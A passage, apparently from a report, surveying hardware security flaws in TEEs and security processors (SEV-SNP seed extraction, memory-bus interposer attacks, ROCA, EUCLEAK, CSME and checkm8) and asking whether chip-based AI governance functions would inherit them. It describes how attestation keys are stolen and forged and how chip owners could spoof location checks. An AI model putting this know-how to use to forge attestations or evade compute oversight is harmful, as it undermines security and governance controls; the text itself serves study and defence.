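AMD can patch most of these flaws, but in SEV and SEV-ES a patch did not make attestation reports trustworthy again, because each chip's attestation key never changed. An attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, extract the key, and sign a report for any firmware version.

Like SGX, SEV-SNP derives a different key for each version, starting from a secret root seed inside the chip. In simplified form, the root seed belongs to version 255, and the chip hashes it once for each version below that. The seed for version 21 takes 234 hashes and the seed for version 20 takes 235. Reversing a hash is impractical, so someone who steals the seed for version 20 can calculate the seeds for version 19 and below, but not the one for version 21. Only the first code to run, which AMD builds permanently into the chip, is supposed to have access to the root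 seed.

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an EPYC Milan processor using only software. They first ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had listed in a 2021 security bulletin without technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the chip's secrets but had not properly blocked writes, which let them recover the seed. The attack requires control of the whole server, including its firmware, but SEV-SNP's threat model assumes an attacker has that control.

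With the root seed, an attacker can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet written, so no later update can restore trust in that chip. Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan, the oldest generation with SEV-SNP. Each chip has its own seed, so an attacker would have to repeat the extraction for every chip whose reports they wanted to forge.

### Deterministic memory encryption

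Deterministic encryption, the weakness behind the memory-bus attacks of 2025, cannot be fixed by microcode or firmware updates. Current Intel and AMD servers encrypt data on its way to main memory using a key and the physical address. The same data therefore looks different at different addresses, but writing it to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result.

Suppose a program goes through a 256-bit secret key and writes each bit, 0 or 1, to the same address. Someone who can observe the memory traffic sees only two encrypted values, P and Q, in a sequence such as P, P, Q, P. They cannot decrypt either value, but they know that one means 0 and the other means 1, so they have two possible keys to try instead of 2²⁵⁶.

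SGX on PCs did not have this weakness. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that its encryption also used a value that changed with every write, so the observer would have seen 256 unrelated results. But the processor has to store these values, fetch them, and make sure that nobody has restored old ones. With an 8-byte value for every 64-byte line, they would take up an eighth as much space as the data, or 128 GB for 1 TB of protected memory. Chuang and colleagues describe the change to deterministic encryption as a way to raise SGX's encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The server version also stopped protecting against tampering and the restoring of old data.

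This was a reasonable trade-off for a company that wanted to protect large virtual machines in guarded buildings. It also left SGX on servers, TDX and SEV-SNP vulnerable in the same way to anyone who could connect equipment to the memory.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Three attacks exploited this in the autumn of 2025, all using an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM also redirects protected addresses so that the attacker can read or replace what is stored there.

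| Attack | Public | Memory type | Systems broken | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 30 September 2025 | DDR4 | SGX and SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

The attacks were newsworthy largely because they cost so little. According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier work had put the cost of observing memory traffic at about $170,000, and people who ran services on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, stressed that the problem was in the hardware architecture. Battering RAM worked despite the software fixes Intel and AMD had released for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the team (2024).

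WireTap recovered an SGX machine's signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The researchers could then forge attestations that passed Intel's verification software. They used one to join the test network of Secret Network, the blockchain whose shared secret was exposed in 2022, and received the test network's shared secret.

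TEE.fail extended the attack to the current generation of servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was "UpToDate", meaning it had every security update Intel required. With this key they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX statement. Neither installing security updates nor accepting only fully updated machines protects against this attack.

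They then tested services that depend on these attestations:

- BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract secrets from it and profit by trading ahead of its users without detection.
- Dstack is a set of tools for running applications in TDX virtual machines. The researchers broke TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on it.
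- Two applications built on dstack use Nvidia's confidential computing. The researchers presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own and ran the work with no TEE protection at all.
- Secret Network again lost its master key. This time the researchers read a machine's key directly out of the enclave, without needing a forged attestation.

The dstack result is the most important one for Nvidia's customers. Chuang and colleagues used a forged TDX attestation to hide the fact that no confidential virtual machine was connected to the GPU. The GPU's own signature was genuine, and they did not break into the GPU or steal its key.

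AMD's attestation key did not leak in the same way. Sakurai notes that SGX and TDX machines keep the attestation key in main memory while using it, so it crosses the wires that the attacker is watching. AMD's Secure Processor instead signs reports on a separate core. But Chuang and colleagues did extract signing keys from OpenSSL running in a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 server. The server had Ciphertext Hiding, a new feature that keeps the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory but has no effect on someone who observes the memory traffic directly.

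### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD and Intel both replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise referred to its earlier position. It had already explained the limits of its server encryption in a 2021 paper.

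In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks that redirect addresses. This may help against Battering RAM. The mode does not make the encryption less repetitive, so an attacker who only observes can still compare encrypted values. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the encryption on existing processors.

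The vendors' answer is good enough for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and worries about hackers, other customers or a remote administrator. These attackers may take over the host's software, but they cannot attach a device to its memory. The company still has to trust everyone who can enter the data centre. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible threats, and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

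The answer is much less satisfactory for a customer who does not trust the cloud provider, because the provider owns the building and the servers. The usual sales argument is that a TEE keeps data safe even from the provider. Goodin (2025) notes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the vendors promise safety even after an attacker fully compromises the operating system. That promise can be true while the data remains exposed to a technician, and a customer could easily miss the difference.

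The answer fails completely where the attacker owns the machine. Many blockchain services let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation, so they rely on the chip to restrict what its owner can do. WireTap recommends that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members. A governance function would have the same weakness if the chip's owner wanted to evade it.

### Checking who owns the machine

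Several services have responded by checking where a machine is or who runs it. One example is Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor. Every processor has a unique identifier, and a cloud provider or other organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors. A customer checks the ordinary attestation, then looks for a matching certificate from an organisation they trust.

If an attacker steals the attestation key from a server at home and copies a cloud provider's published certificate, the forged attestation still traces back to the home server's identifier, because the vendor certified the key for that processor. That identifier does not match the certificate, so the customer rejects the machine. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, or 36% as long as the ordinary verification. Intel has developed a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for SGX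 and TDX, and AMD lets registered cloud providers use an attestation key tied to the provider.

These schemes are cheap and probably worth using, but they protect the customer only as well as the organisation guards its machines. The customer must again trust the provider's staff, which TEEs were meant to make less necessary. The check is also useless if the organisation that signs the certificates is the one the customer wants protection from.

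### A different mechanism from Spectre

The AMD flaws in the table above and the memory-bus attacks don't depend on a wrong prediction, so a processor that never speculated could have the same weaknesses. CacheWarp and StackWarp corrupt the register or memory values that programs see, which Spectre never does, and TEE.fail compares encrypted values outside the processor.

These flaws do spread through product lines in a similar way. AMD used the same ownership-table design in Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, so RMPocalypse affected all three. Rival companies also made the same compromise, as they had with Spectre. Intel and AMD both chose deterministic encryption because they wanted to protect large amounts of memory at an acceptable speed.

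Few people saw the danger in speculation before 2018, but the limits of deterministic encryption were known and documented. The companies accepted these limits because they expected physical attacks to be rare or expensive. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix, partly because the safer encryption in PCs was slow.

A Spectre attack can start from a web page, while a memory-bus attack requires physical access to the server, which limits how many machines an attacker can break into. But an attacker can buy a single server, extract its key and use it to forge attestations. Any service that accepts attestations from unknown machines may accept the forged ones.

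## Separate security processors and designs that limit speculation

The memory-bus attacks could not reach AMD's attestation key because a separate core signs AMD's reports. Many other chips keep their most valuable keys in a small processor separate from the cores that run ordinary programs. Another line of research leaves secrets on the main core and restricts how it speculates.

### What a separate processor removes

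A security processor has its own memory and runs only a few programs, all signed by its manufacturer. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys and records which software a computer started with. It can be a chip on the motherboard or firmware inside a larger security processor. Unlike an SGX enclave, Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor within the phone's main chip. It protects passcodes and fingerprint data. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for roots of trust. OpenTitan began as a stand-alone chip, and Caliptra is a block that companies build into larger data-centre chips.

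The main processor sends requests to the security processor and gets back only results. To sign a document, for example, it sends the document's hash and receives a signature, and the signing key never leaves the security processor.

A separate security processor removes most of the conditions that Meltdown and Spectre depend on. A program on the main core has no address for the security processor's memory, so it cannot load secrets from there as Meltdown does. It also cannot train the security processor's branch predictor from its own code, as in Spectre variant 2, or run on another thread of the security processor's core. The two processors have separate caches, so an attacker cannot time memory accesses to find out what the security processor loaded.

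The attacker can still send requests and time the replies. The NetSpectre attack read data from an ordinary computer over a network in roughly this way. *Citadel* (Drean, Gomez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) gives its speed as 15 bits per hour, so reading a 256-bit key would take about 17 hours. Many security processors also run instructions in order, which leaves few opportunities for speculative leaks.

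Other risks remain. The security processor's firmware can have ordinary bugs, like the one that let Shen and Qin run their own code on AMD's. Someone holding the device can measure its power use or electromagnetic radiation. A security processor is also too small to run a customer's database, so data the main core works on is still exposed there.

### ROCA: predictable keys from a certified library

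ROCA, published in October 2017, was a flaw in Infineon's software library for generating RSA keys. Infineon supplied the library with its security chips, so the flaw reached identity cards, TPMs and other products from many companies.

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes has the private key. To find primes quickly, the library considered only numbers of one form:

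```
p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)
```

Here k and a are random, and M is the product of many small primes. If M were 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, primes above 7 could leave 48 remainders when divided by M, but powers of 65,537 could leave only 12. The library multiplied at least 39 small primes, which excluded nearly all the primes it could otherwise have chosen. The product of two such primes has the same pattern, so anyone can recognise a vulnerable public key and attack it without touching the card.

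Researchers found the flaw by examining many keys exported from smart cards. According to CRoCS's *ROCA*, a page by the Masaryk University laboratory that took part, breaking a 1,024-bit key cost $40 to $80 and breaking a 2,048-bit key cost $20,000 to $40,000. Ars Technica's *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning* (2017) reported that 750,000 Estonian electronic IDs were vulnerable, and that cards from Slovakia and Spain might be too. Estonia's cards used 2,048-bit keys, so forging one important official's signature would have cost $20,000 to $40,000, while breaking all the keys would have cost at least $15 billion.

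TechBeacon's *ROCA encryption #fail* said the flaw was five years old and that the library complied with two international security certification standards. The fix was to replace the keys, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) also advised replacing vulnerable devices. Estonia let cardholders renew their certificates remotely, which replaced their RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys.

### EUCLEAK: fourteen years of leaking signatures

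Infineon's elliptic-curve code already had a different flaw in 2017, but nobody reported it until 2024. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports finding it in secure elements, small chips that store keys and that people often consider inviolable. The YubiKey 5, which people plug into a computer to log in to websites, contains one of these chips.

Each signature in ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve scheme, uses a new secret number k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy this equation:

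```
s × k = h + r × d   (mod n)
```

The number h comes from the message, n is public, and d is the private key. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore solve for d. Infineon's code had to compute the inverse of k, and the time this took depended on k. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic radiation, Roche could recover k and then the private key.

Infineon kept its code secret, so Roche first studied a Feitian card that had a similar chip and could run his own programs. He then extracted the key from a YubiKey 5Ci. His company, NinjaLab, says that newer Infineon chips, including a TPM, are also vulnerable. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level.

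An attacker needs physical access to the device, and Roche's equipment cost €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. These requirements make theft of ordinary people's keys unlikely, but they are less of an obstacle to an attacker who owns the device and wants to extract a key the manufacturer put there.

Infineon's competitors made similar mistakes. Roche recalls in a talk that NinjaLab cloned Google's Titan security key in 2021 through a side channel in NXP's elliptic-curve code.

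### Flaws in Intel's and Apple's boot code

Intel's security processor, the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), is a block in the chipset or main chip with its own boot code, memory and encryption circuits. It checks the firmware of other blocks before they run it, and it can act as a TPM and protect films from copying. Intel (2020) describes CVE-2019-0090, a flaw in how the CSME starts.

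An IOMMU controls which other blocks can access the CSME's memory. On affected chips, it is off whenever the CSME restarts, and the boot code takes several hundred microseconds to turn it on. During that time, an attacker who controls the firmware of another block, such as the one that processes sensor data, can read and change the CSME's memory. This could give the attacker the chipset key, from which the CSME derives its other keys, and let them forge the CSME's attestations. SGX uses separate keys and was largely unaffected.

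Intel learned of the flaw from a partner and published an advisory in May 2019, according to SecurityWeek. The security company Positive Technologies later discovered the flaw independently. In *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders*, the company wrote that the flaw affected most Intel chipsets from the previous five years and warned that nobody could detect the theft of a key.

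Intel cannot change the boot code in the affected chips, so it released firmware that blocks access from other parts of the chip before the CSME restarts. Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies told TechTarget that this closed one route and that people would soon find others. By June 2020, Intel was closing another, through the USB debugging port on Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake chips. "Unfixable" is accurate for the boot code but overstates the danger to a machine with current firmware. Dark Reading's *Physical Flaws* called the problem mostly mitigated, although Positive Technologies had built a working attack that it did not release.

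Apple had a similar problem. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an exploit for the boot code of Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which were used in phones from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reported that it affected hundreds of millions of devices. Tom's Guide's *New Hack Unlocks 'Hundreds of Millions' of iPhones* noted that the attacker must have the device in hand. The exploit leaves the boot code unchanged, according to Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019).

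Checkm8 exploits the permanent code that starts the phone's main processor. The Secure Enclave has its own boot code, so checkm8 alone did not reveal the keys stored there. The exploit is evidence of the risks of permanent boot code, but it also supports keeping keys in a separate processor.

| Flaw | Public | Products affected | Time unnoticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | October 2017 | 750,000 Estonian ID cards, TPMs and other smart cards | About 5 years | New keys, after an update or on a new device |
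| CVE-2019-0090 | May 2019 | Most Intel chipsets of about five years | About 4 years | Firmware workarounds, with a full fix only in new chips |
| checkm8 | September 2019 | Hundreds of millions of Apple devices | About 8 years | Only in new chips |
| EUCLEAK | September 2024 | YubiKey 5 and other products with Infineon's code, number unknown | 14 years | New code, which older YubiKeys cannot install |

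None of these flaws involved speculation, so removing speculation would not have prevented them. They spread in the same way as processor flaws, because many products used the same library or boot code. Certification may have encouraged this sharing, since a company that buys a certified chip has less reason to write its own cryptographic code or examine the supplier's.

### Permanent code and updatable code

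Manufacturers store boot code in read-only memory (ROM) so that attackers cannot change it, but this also prevented Apple from repairing checkm8. Yubico similarly made the YubiKey's firmware impossible to update after sale. This protects owners from malicious updates but also kept them from getting the EUCLEAK fix. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists all YubiKey 5 devices with firmware before 5.7.0 as vulnerable, and their owners have to buy new ones to get rid of the flaw.

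Updatable code lets the manufacturer repair such mistakes, but the chip then has to verify that each update is genuine, usually by checking its signature with a public key stored in ROM or fuses. Anyone who controls the matching private key can install any code, whether they are the manufacturer, a thief or a government that can compel the manufacturer to sign. The signature check can also be faulty, as it was for AMD's microcode.

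As with AMD's SEV, an attacker may also reinstall an old version with a known flaw, because its signature remains valid. Chips can prevent this by permanently recording the oldest version they will accept. According to Intel's paper, the CSME in Cannon Lake chipsets can do this, but the CSME in Skylake and Kaby Lake chipsets cannot. On some other chips, the protection works only if the computer maker enabled it during production.

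Most designs combine the two approaches, with a small ROM that checks larger, updatable firmware. If the firmware leaks a key, the manufacturer can fix the firmware and issue a new key, as Intel does for SGX. This works only while the ROM is secure. Intel writes that it can no longer replace the keys securely once someone has compromised the CSME's ROM.

Putting as little as possible in ROM is sensible because any mistake there lasts as long as the chip. Cryptographic code should go in the updatable part where possible, since Infineon's code needed a repair after 14 years. The ROM still needs enough cryptography to check a signature, and anyone who relies on the chip has to trust whoever holds the update key.

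### Isolating programs on the main core

Some research processors try to give an enclave much of this separation on the main core. *MI6* (Bourgeat, Lebedev and colleagues, 2018) describes an out-of-order processor that keeps enclaves apart from other software. The processor divides the last-level cache between programs and has an instruction that clears what an enclave leaves in the core. Protected programs ran about 16.4% slower on average. But commercial enclaves usually exchange data with the outside world through memory shared with other programs, which MI6 does not allow.

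Citadel builds on MI6 and restores shared memory. If an enclave contains a variant 1 gadget and the probe array is in shared memory, a speculative load can still reveal the secret 83 through the cache line it selects. Citadel's "safe mode" therefore delays each load from shared memory until it is no longer speculative. The processor can still load speculatively from the enclave's private memory, whose cache lines the attacker cannot observe.

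This is slow for programs that use shared memory heavily, so programmers can turn on a "burst mode" for short pieces of code. An analysis tool first checks that speculation in that code cannot reveal secrets. In one test program, the tool found a pattern resembling a Spectre gadget, which the researchers removed by adding one line.

They built Citadel as a two-core RISC-V processor on a programmable chip, where it ran Linux at 30 MHz.

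| Program in the enclave | Safe mode only | With burst mode |
|---|---|---|
| Signing messages | 4% slower | 1.8% slower |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 3.2% slower | 3.5% slower |
| The same, with the model in shared memory | 175% slower | 4.8% slower |

These results are encouraging, but they come from three small tests on a slow prototype and may not carry over to a commercial server chip. The slowdown also depends on how the cache is divided. Giving every program an equal share slowed the signing program by 67.8%, while shares that suited each program's needs slowed it by 0.08%.

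Citadel protects enclaves but not ordinary programs. Drean and colleagues exclude physical attacks, Rowhammer (which corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows), and leaks through an enclave's total running time. Turning speculation off entirely would help against these timing leaks for carefully written cryptographic code, but it made the signing program take almost ten times as long.

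### Delaying instructions that could leak

Speculative taint tracking (STT) protects all programs on a core and needs no change to software. In the variant 1 example, it works as follows:

1. The processor marks the register that receives the secret, 83, as tainted, because the speculative load may turn out to be a mistake.
2. It carries out the multiplication and marks the result as tainted too.
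3. It holds back the load from `array2`, because the address depends on tainted data and the load would change the cache.
4. When the bounds check fails, the processor discards everything, and no cache line reveals the secret.

If the check succeeds, the processor removes the mark and continues. Non-Speculative Data Access (NDA) is simpler. It withholds the result of a speculative load from every later instruction, including the harmless multiplication.

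Early simulations suggested that Speculative Taint Tracking (STT) and Non-speculative Data Access (NDA) would cause a modest slowdown, with the processor completing 8.4% to 10.7% fewer instructions per clock cycle. *ShadowBinding* (Kvalsvik, 2025) implemented both in the detailed design of BOOM, an open-source RISC-V core. Two versions of STT reduced the overall performance of the fastest configuration by 35% and 27%, and NDA reduced it by 22%.

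Much of the difference comes from clock speed, which the simulations had ignored. A fast processor prepares several instructions in each cycle, and one may depend on another. The original version of STT has to pass taint marks through the whole chain of dependent instructions within one cycle, so the cycle must be longer. NDA lets the processor do less during speculation, but it is simple enough to run at a higher clock speed. Kvalsvik expects a slowdown of well over 30% on leading commercial cores, though this is an extrapolation from a few configurations of a slower core.

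STT and this version of NDA protect only data that the processor loaded speculatively. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, illustrate the gap with a small change to variant 1:

```
x = A[y];
if (y < size_A)
    temp &= B[x * 64];
```

The program loads x from `A[y]` before the check, as part of its normal execution, so the processor does not keep x tainted. If the processor then mispredicts the check, it can load a line of B that reveals x. An encryption key that a program has already loaded for legitimate use is exposed in the same way.

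Other designs try to hide speculative changes to the cache or undo them. Drean and colleagues list slowdowns of 21% to 72% for InvisiSpec and similar designs, which protect only against cache side channels. These designs can also contain mistakes. *AMuLeT* (2025) describes automated simulator tests of InvisiSpec, STT and two other defences. Within three hours, the tests found three new programming errors and three new design flaws, and confirmed three known ones. One of the defences, proposed in 2024, had a leak similar to variant 1.

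### Contracts between hardware and software

All these processors could implement the instruction set correctly and still be insecure because it does not specify timing. Guarnieri and colleagues propose adding a contract that specifies what each instruction may reveal, such as the address of every load. A contract trace is produced by following a program's instructions and recording everything the contract allows them to reveal.

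```
If    contract trace (p, s1) = contract trace (p, s2)
then  hardware trace (p, s1) = hardware trace (p, s2)
```

Here p is any program, and s1 and s2 are two starting states, which might differ only in a secret key. The hardware trace is everything the attacker can observe. A processor satisfies the contract if this rule always holds. The programmer then only has to make sure that secrets do not change the contract trace, and does not need to know how the caches and predictors work.

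Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the example of a processor that takes 32 cycles for most divisions but only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. Its leakage contract must therefore specify that a division reveals the divisor. A program can safely divide a secret by a public number, but dividing any number by a secret is unsafe.

Writing a contract by hand requires detailed knowledge of the processor. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) presents LeaSyn, a tool that automates the work. LeaSyn runs pairs of test programs and proposes a contract that accounts for every difference in timing. It then searches for leaks that the contract misses, such as the difference between dividing by 0 and by 5, and revises the contract each time it finds one. When it finds no more, it tries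 to prove that none exist. LeaSyn produced proven contracts for six open-source RISC-V processors, each in under 48 hours.

A contract does not slow a processor down, but it leaves programmers to prevent leaks, which may require slower code. The proofs also apply only to the modelled attacker. LeaSyn's attacker sees when instructions finish but, unlike Roche, cannot measure radiation. Still, a contract-based check of Infineon's code could well have caught EUCLEAK, because the steps of the computation depended on a secret.

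Large commercial processors are much harder to verify. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that a simple in-order core meets a contract covering only what a program does without speculation. Out-of-order cores do not meet that contract, even with taint tracking. In *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026) write that researchers do not understand precisely how current processors speculate, and that some leaks appear only when two kinds of speculation interact. A proof that omits one of those kinds can miss such a leak.

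Proofs are therefore most practical for the kind of core that a security processor uses. OpenTitan and Caliptra both have small RISC-V cores with published designs.

### What open designs can and cannot show

Publishing a design lets outsiders test and prove things they would otherwise have to work out by experiment. Roche had to find a second product with a similar chip before he could understand Infineon's code. The researchers who discovered ROCA had to infer the formula for the primes from generated keys, but a cryptographer who read the code might have noticed it in an afternoon. Kvalsvik could measure the actual overhead of taint tracking only because BOOM's design is public.

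As with T-Head's published C910 core, access to the design does not guarantee that someone will find a flaw in time. Evaluators have access to source code at the highest certification levels, but they still missed EUCLEAK about 80 times.

Publishing a design also does not prove that the finished chip matches it. LeaSyn's proofs apply to design files. To make a chip, a company converts such files into circuits, adds memory, fuses and other parts that are often proprietary, and sends the result to a factory. A mistake or deliberate change at any of these stages would not appear in the published files. Leaks through power use and radiation depend on the chip's physical layout, which the files may not include.

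A user of open-source software can compile the code and compare the result with the program they received, but a chip's owner has no equivalent check. A laboratory can remove a chip's layers one by one and photograph the circuits, but this is expensive and destroys the chip, and the next chip might be different. Attestation does not solve the problem, because an altered chip with a valid key can sign the same statement as a genuine one.

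According to Intel, a central facility generates the CSME's chipset keys, encrypts them with a key shared by the whole chip family, and sends them to the factories that program them into the chips. If Intel published the CSME's design, outsiders could check how the chip uses its key, but they would still have to take Intel's word that nobody kept a copy of it.

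## Would governance functions built into chips inherit these flaws?

Some policy researchers want governance functions, such as location checks and licences, to help enforce rules about AI. Most of their proposals build on attestation keys, TEEs and signed firmware, which Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell. These functions would therefore start with the weaknesses those features have today. How much a flaw matters depends on what the function needs from the chip. A leaked signing key could ruin a function that relies on it, but some functions keep no secrets.

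### The main proposals

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but officials have no reliable way to track a chip after it leaves the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

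Location verification would make this harder. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, five in each direction, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Using several landmarks can narrow down the chip's location.

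O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain that slow replies are not a serious problem because they only widen the circle where the chip could be, and a regulator can assume the worst about any chip whose circle includes a forbidden country. Unusually fast replies are more worrying. Ordinary internet connections are slow and indirect, so a regulator would adjust its distance estimates for typical delays. An owner with a faster private line could then make a chip seem closer than it is.

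Offline licensing would limit how much work a chip can do without permission. For example, a licence might allow one chip to run for 5.2 quadrillion clock cycles, or about 30 days at 2 GHz.

1. The licence provider writes the chip's device number and a serial number into the licence and signs it with a private key, which stays with the provider.
2. The chip checks the signature with the provider's public key, which the factory stored in memory that nobody can change. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and has not been used before.
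3. A meter on the chip counts clock cycles.
4. When the count reaches the limit, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

Intel already sells a commercial version of this idea, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain chip features.

An attested workload is a computing job that comes with a signed statement of what ran. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes building on the private AI services that companies such as Apple and WhatsApp already run in TEEs. Users of these services check an attestation before they send any data. An auditor could use the same kind of check to confirm that a server runs an approved model with the required safety filters, without seeing anyone's conversations.

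CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes combining several functions in a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and the chip had a current licence where the rules required one.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) goes further with a design called flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip, its memory and a separate secure processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the secure processor, which could encrypt or block it. The secure processor's firmware would contain the rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip.

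### What existed by late 2026

The closest product to these proposals was Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA (2026) announced on 11 May to help operators monitor large numbers of GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program that sends readings from their servers to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, Fleet Intelligence can also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* reports that the service checks the GPU's firmware using Nvidia's own root certificates.

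An Nvidia official said software then in development would estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that this feature relied on the GPU's confidential-computing functions.

The tool can monitor GPUs but cannot disable them. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it would probably do little to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol if they wanted official partner status. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia said on 30 November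 it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool, which already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits.

Congress was considering a legal requirement, the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

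The House committee's March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act is looser than the location-verification law that supporters describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and which includes periodic on-site audits. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) likewise reported that the bill, which the committee passed 42 to 0, did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, however, repeats a congressional summary that describes the act as a location-verification law.

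Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who expects a periodic audit can move the chips beforehand. The Malaysian case supports this concern, since the chips were in place for the inspectors and were moved out afterwards. The bill would also require companies to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a chip's location. Exported chips would need a basic mechanism within a year of the bill becoming law, but Rehman estimates that stronger ones might take about four years.

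The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence suggests that Foster is right that Nvidia can build the feature, but it is harder to stop a chip's owner from fooling it.

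### What each function needs from the chip

A governance function may need the chip to keep a secret, to compute correctly, or to keep responding.

| Function | Where the logic runs | Secret key on the device | Unaltered computation | Continued operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signing code on the chip, with clocks at outside servers | Yes, to sign replies | Mainly for the signing code | Yes, to answer each challenge |
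| Offline licensing | Licence check, meter and throttle on the chip | No, only a public key and a device number | Yes | Yes, because the meter must count all work and keep its total when the power is off |
| Attested workloads | TEEs on the processor and GPU | Yes, to sign statements | Yes, for both the measurement and the measured software | Yes, if the statements must cover all the chip's work |
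| FlexHEG | Secure processor in a sealed enclosure | Yes, to sign and encrypt | Yes | Yes, including the tamper sensors |

Attacks such as Spectre and Foreshadow mainly threaten functions that depend on a secret key. O'Gara and colleagues note that if an owner can read a chip's location key and load it onto a second chip, the second chip can answer from an approved country while the first is somewhere else. The landmark servers would receive valid signatures with plausible delays. Workload attestation has the same weakness, as TEE.fail showed by forging Intel attestations.

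A licence check is different because the chip holds only the provider's public key. Anyone may know that key, since it can only check signatures, not create them. Speculation alone cannot bypass the check, because the processor discards the results of a wrong guess.

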